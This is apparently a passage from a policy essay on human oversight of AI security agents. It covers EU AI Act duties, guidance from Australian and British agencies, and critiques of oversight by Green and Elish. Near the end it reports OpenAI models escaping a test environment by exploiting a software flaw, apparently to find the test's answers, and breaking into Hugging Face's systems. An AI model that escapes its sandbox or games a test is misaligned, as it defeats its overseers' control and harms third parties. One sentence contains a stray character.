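| Interpret the output correctly | The analyst knows what evidence lies behind a 50% probability of ransomware |
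| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The analyst can refuse the isolation or reconnect the server |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The analyst can halt the agent without leaving the server half configured |

The last of these is awkward for cyber defence because halting an agent also stops it from protecting the rest of the network. The provider would therefore have to work out which state is safe.

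The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it may seem. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness may achieve little. In the hiring and lending experiment by European Commission researchers, warning people that the AI model might discriminate did not change how often they followed it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A vendor that displays a warning can't stop a customer from leaving one analyst with 11 questions an hour.

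The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

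*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises companies for presenting an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart may show that the head of infrastructure can approve isolating a server, but not whether anyone with that authority can be reached at 3 a.m.

If a deployer has reason to believe that a high-risk system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. A SOC under this duty might have to switch off its defensive agent during an attack, so it would need another way to monitor and contain intruders. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how defence would continue if the AI tools failed.

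### When the duties start

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

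High-risk systems already in use by those dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An AI agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months could soon lose the exemption, but it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

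Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to nearly every SOC in the EU that uses AI. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure, as far as they could, that this understanding was sufficient, but under the amended article they need not guarantee any particular level. A short course on the agent's known errors would probably be enough to comply, though it might do little to help analysts catch those errors.

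### Does a cyber-defence tool count as high-risk?

Most SOC tools probably aren't high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The closest entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions a system must meet to be high-risk under this entry. Its maker must intend it as a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of that infrastructure, and the government must have designated its user a "critical entity". An ordinary retailer's SOC tools would fail at least the last two.

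Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to intrusions.

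The tool in that example only raises alerts, and it runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that could disconnect a controller in a power station is harder to classify. Its vendor may intend it purely for cyber security, which would suggest that the exclusion applies. But the definition of a safety component, as amended in July, also covers a component whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Vendors have an incentive to describe such an agent as purely a cyber security product. Until a court rules, a power company would be wise to plan as if the high-risk duties applied.

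The exclusion for critical infrastructure may not extend to regulated products. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treats AI cyber security components in wireless devices as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft guidelines treat cyber security AI in regulated products as potentially high-risk. A home router with a built-in AI intrusion blocker might therefore face stricter rules than an agent that can isolate any computer in a bank.

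These interpretations could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May, before the new definition of a safety component became law. Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

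### What the agencies advise

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide when the agent needs approval. This fits the benchmark results, in which agents often failed to ask for facts they needed. Under the guidance, organisations should classify each action by its likely impact and reversibility, and require a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it, which makes sense because an intruder who has taken over an agent would want the logs gone.

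The agencies suggest that several AI agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But three copies of the same model reading the same outdated change ticket may well all approve the isolation.

The agencies want autonomy to grow in stages, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's access. They say an uncertain agent should, by default, stop and escalate to a person. They also recommend keeping some functions running when others fail, which in a security operations centre could mean throttling a server while the agent waits for an answer.

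Australia's guidance on cyber defence limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". But it also recommends a human in the loop for "high impact or state-changing actions", and every containment action changes the state of something. Isolating a laptop could therefore meet all three conditions and still need a person's approval at the time. The sensible reading is that advance approval is enough for the laptop, while isolating an important server needs a person's approval at the time. A person should also approve destructive or irreversible steps in recovery, such as rolling back data.

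The NCSC's interim advice focuses more on keeping an agent within its limits. According to Turner, the NCSC tells organisations to write down what the agent may do and which "red lines" it must not cross. The agent's instructions should explain when to stop and ask a person. The NCSC also warns against relying on instructions alone, partly because an agent on a long task may lose important ones when it condenses its record of earlier work. A rule such as "never isolate the payroll server" therefore belongs in separate software that can block the command.

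Stopping an agent may also take more than ending its program. The NCSC suggests being able to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying AI model. If several agents share one connection, the organisation should run a drill to find out what else cutting it would switch off.

Industrial control systems call for more caution than office computers, which usually work again once reconnected, because mistakes in control systems have physical effects. If a basement floods while a pump controller is offline, reconnecting the controller doesn't remove the water. Under the 2025 principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether a control system needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The Australian guidance warns against poorly governed connections that let AI act directly in industrial environments.

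### Low-risk tasks and machine speed

The British government's positions on AI agents are hard to reconcile. The NCSC co-wrote the six-agency guidance, which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But it is also planning Cyber Shield, whose agents would defend national infrastructure in real time.

Australia's advice contains the same tension. Its cyber defence guidance describes AI running many response playbooks "at machine speed" across several incidents at once, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still called agentic AI a potentially "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, even after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The directorate advised starting with lower-risk uses and extending autonomy only as confidence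 and assurance mature.

The conflict is partly a matter of timing, because the cautious advice is about what organisations should deploy today and Cyber Shield is a research programme with years to run. Preapproval also reduces the conflict slightly, because a person can make the decision in advance. For example, if a manager decides in March that the agent may isolate any laptop with two independent signs of attack, the agent can do so within seconds in June.

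But none of these documents gives a test for when an action is safe enough to hand over. "As assurance matures" could require a record of 300 correct isolations, or only a正 confident presentation to the board. Reserving high-impact decisions for people also works least well when several incidents happen at once, because those decisions then arrive together and may all go to the same analyst.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

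Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms governments use. Some forbid decisions without any human involvement, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

Green finds two flaws in this approach. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality, so the policies provide little protection. Second, and worse, the policies can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a faulty algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and critics then argue about the reviewer instead of whether anyone should use the algorithm at all.

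The first flaw matches much of the experimental evidence, including the finding that security analysts missed nearly half of the malicious emails an AI agent had wrongly cleared. The second is harder to measure but easy to imagine in a SOC. A board that would refuse to let an unproven agent isolate servers alone might accept it once an analyst has to approve its actions. If the analyst then approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect still acting alone. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

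Green wrote about public decisions such as who receives benefits or bail, where an agency can often decide not to use an algorithm. A SOC cannot do without automation as easily, but it can still decline to give the software authority over important servers.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

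A SOC's own records could have this effect. Suppose the night analyst approves isolating the server after seeing only the agent's summary, while five other questions are waiting. The log records the analyst's name, the time and the word "approved". It probably doesn't record that the vendor never set up the agent to test whether renamed files still open, or that managers had cut the night shift to one person.

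The legal outcome of the Uber crash partly supports Elish. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, although investigators criticised its oversight of its drivers. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. However, the driver had been looking at a phone, so this isn't a clear case of blaming someone who couldn't have prevented the crash.

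Operators don't always take the blame. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision, and the regulator fined Knight Capital after its losses. A handful of famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed.

### Testing oversight and sharing out the duties

One reply to Green is that human oversight needs evidence, like any other safeguard. Green proposes something similar for governments. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and that research supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case before it could proceed.

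A company can do a simpler version. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, because vendors' claims and demonstrations don't show how a tool will perform there. Those tests could also check whether analysts catch the tool's mistakes. If the night shift catches three of 20 planted errors, the company shouldn't count the shift's approval as protection. It could hire more people, give them better evidence or take the permission away from the agent. Testing doesn't fully answer Green's objection, since an organisation that wants to use the agent may also choose easy tests.

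The reply to Elish is to hold everyone with control over the outcome responsible. In the server case, the vendor would answer for an agent that didn't check the files, senior managers for leaving one analyst on duty, the engineers for the outdated ticket, and the analyst for ignoring any evidence they had time to check. SecODD's accountability records divide duties similarly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* recommends deciding before deployment who owns an agent, who approves and reviews its actions, and who can stop it.

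The Australian guidance is ambiguous about who is accountable. It says that accountability for outcomes should stay with "the human cyber defender", but it describes its readers, the cyber defenders, as chief information security officers and other senior leaders. If the phrase means these leaders, the advice is sound, because they control the budget, the staffing and the choice of agent. An organisation should make that meaning explicit before someone applies the phrase to a junior analyst, who could become a crumple zone.

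The same document lists questions for buyers to ask vendors, including how the product prevents automation bias and who is accountable when the AI makes an error. Buyers can turn the answers into contract terms. For example, a contract might require the vendor to disclose the agent's error rate on important servers and give notice before changing the model.

Some EU laws allow managers or vendors to be held liable. The NIS2 directive (2022) requires the management of organisations in important sectors to approve and oversee their cyber security measures, and allows managers to be held liable for breaches of the rules. New product liability rules, which cover goods sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let people claim for harm from defective software without proving negligence. Companies can't use these rules to recover lost business, so a firm whose AI agent wrongly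 took payroll offline would still depend mainly on its contract with the vendor for compensation.

An internal policy can't settle who is liable to outsiders either, but it can preserve the evidence a court would need, such as what the agent recommended, what the analyst saw and how long they had to decide. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that this is difficult when several agents each make part of a decision, because the records are scattered and no single step explains the result.

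### When a defence reaches across a border

Automated defence can affect people unconnected with the attack, including people in other countries. Blocking one internet address may cut off hundreds of unrelated websites that share it. A SOC in London may isolate a server that a German clinic relies on, making German and EU law relevant. The AI Act can apply to organisations outside the EU when people in the EU use an AI system's output, so a British company with European subsidiaries can't assume it is exempt.

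Acting on an attacker's machine is riskier still. The machine is often an innocent person's hijacked computer, perhaps in a third country. Unauthorised access is a crime in most countries, and defending one's own network is generally no excuse. An operating envelope should therefore confine an agent to systems that the agent's owner controls or has permission to act on. Instructions may not be enough to keep it there. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, apparently to look for the test's answers.

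Turner reports that the NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for instance by using internet addresses that lead back to the owner and adding identifying details to outgoing messages. Staff at a clinic harmed by an agent would then know whom to contact. Tracing the owner would not settle which country's courts would hear a claim for the damage, and an agent that acts in four countries within a minute could raise that question in each one.
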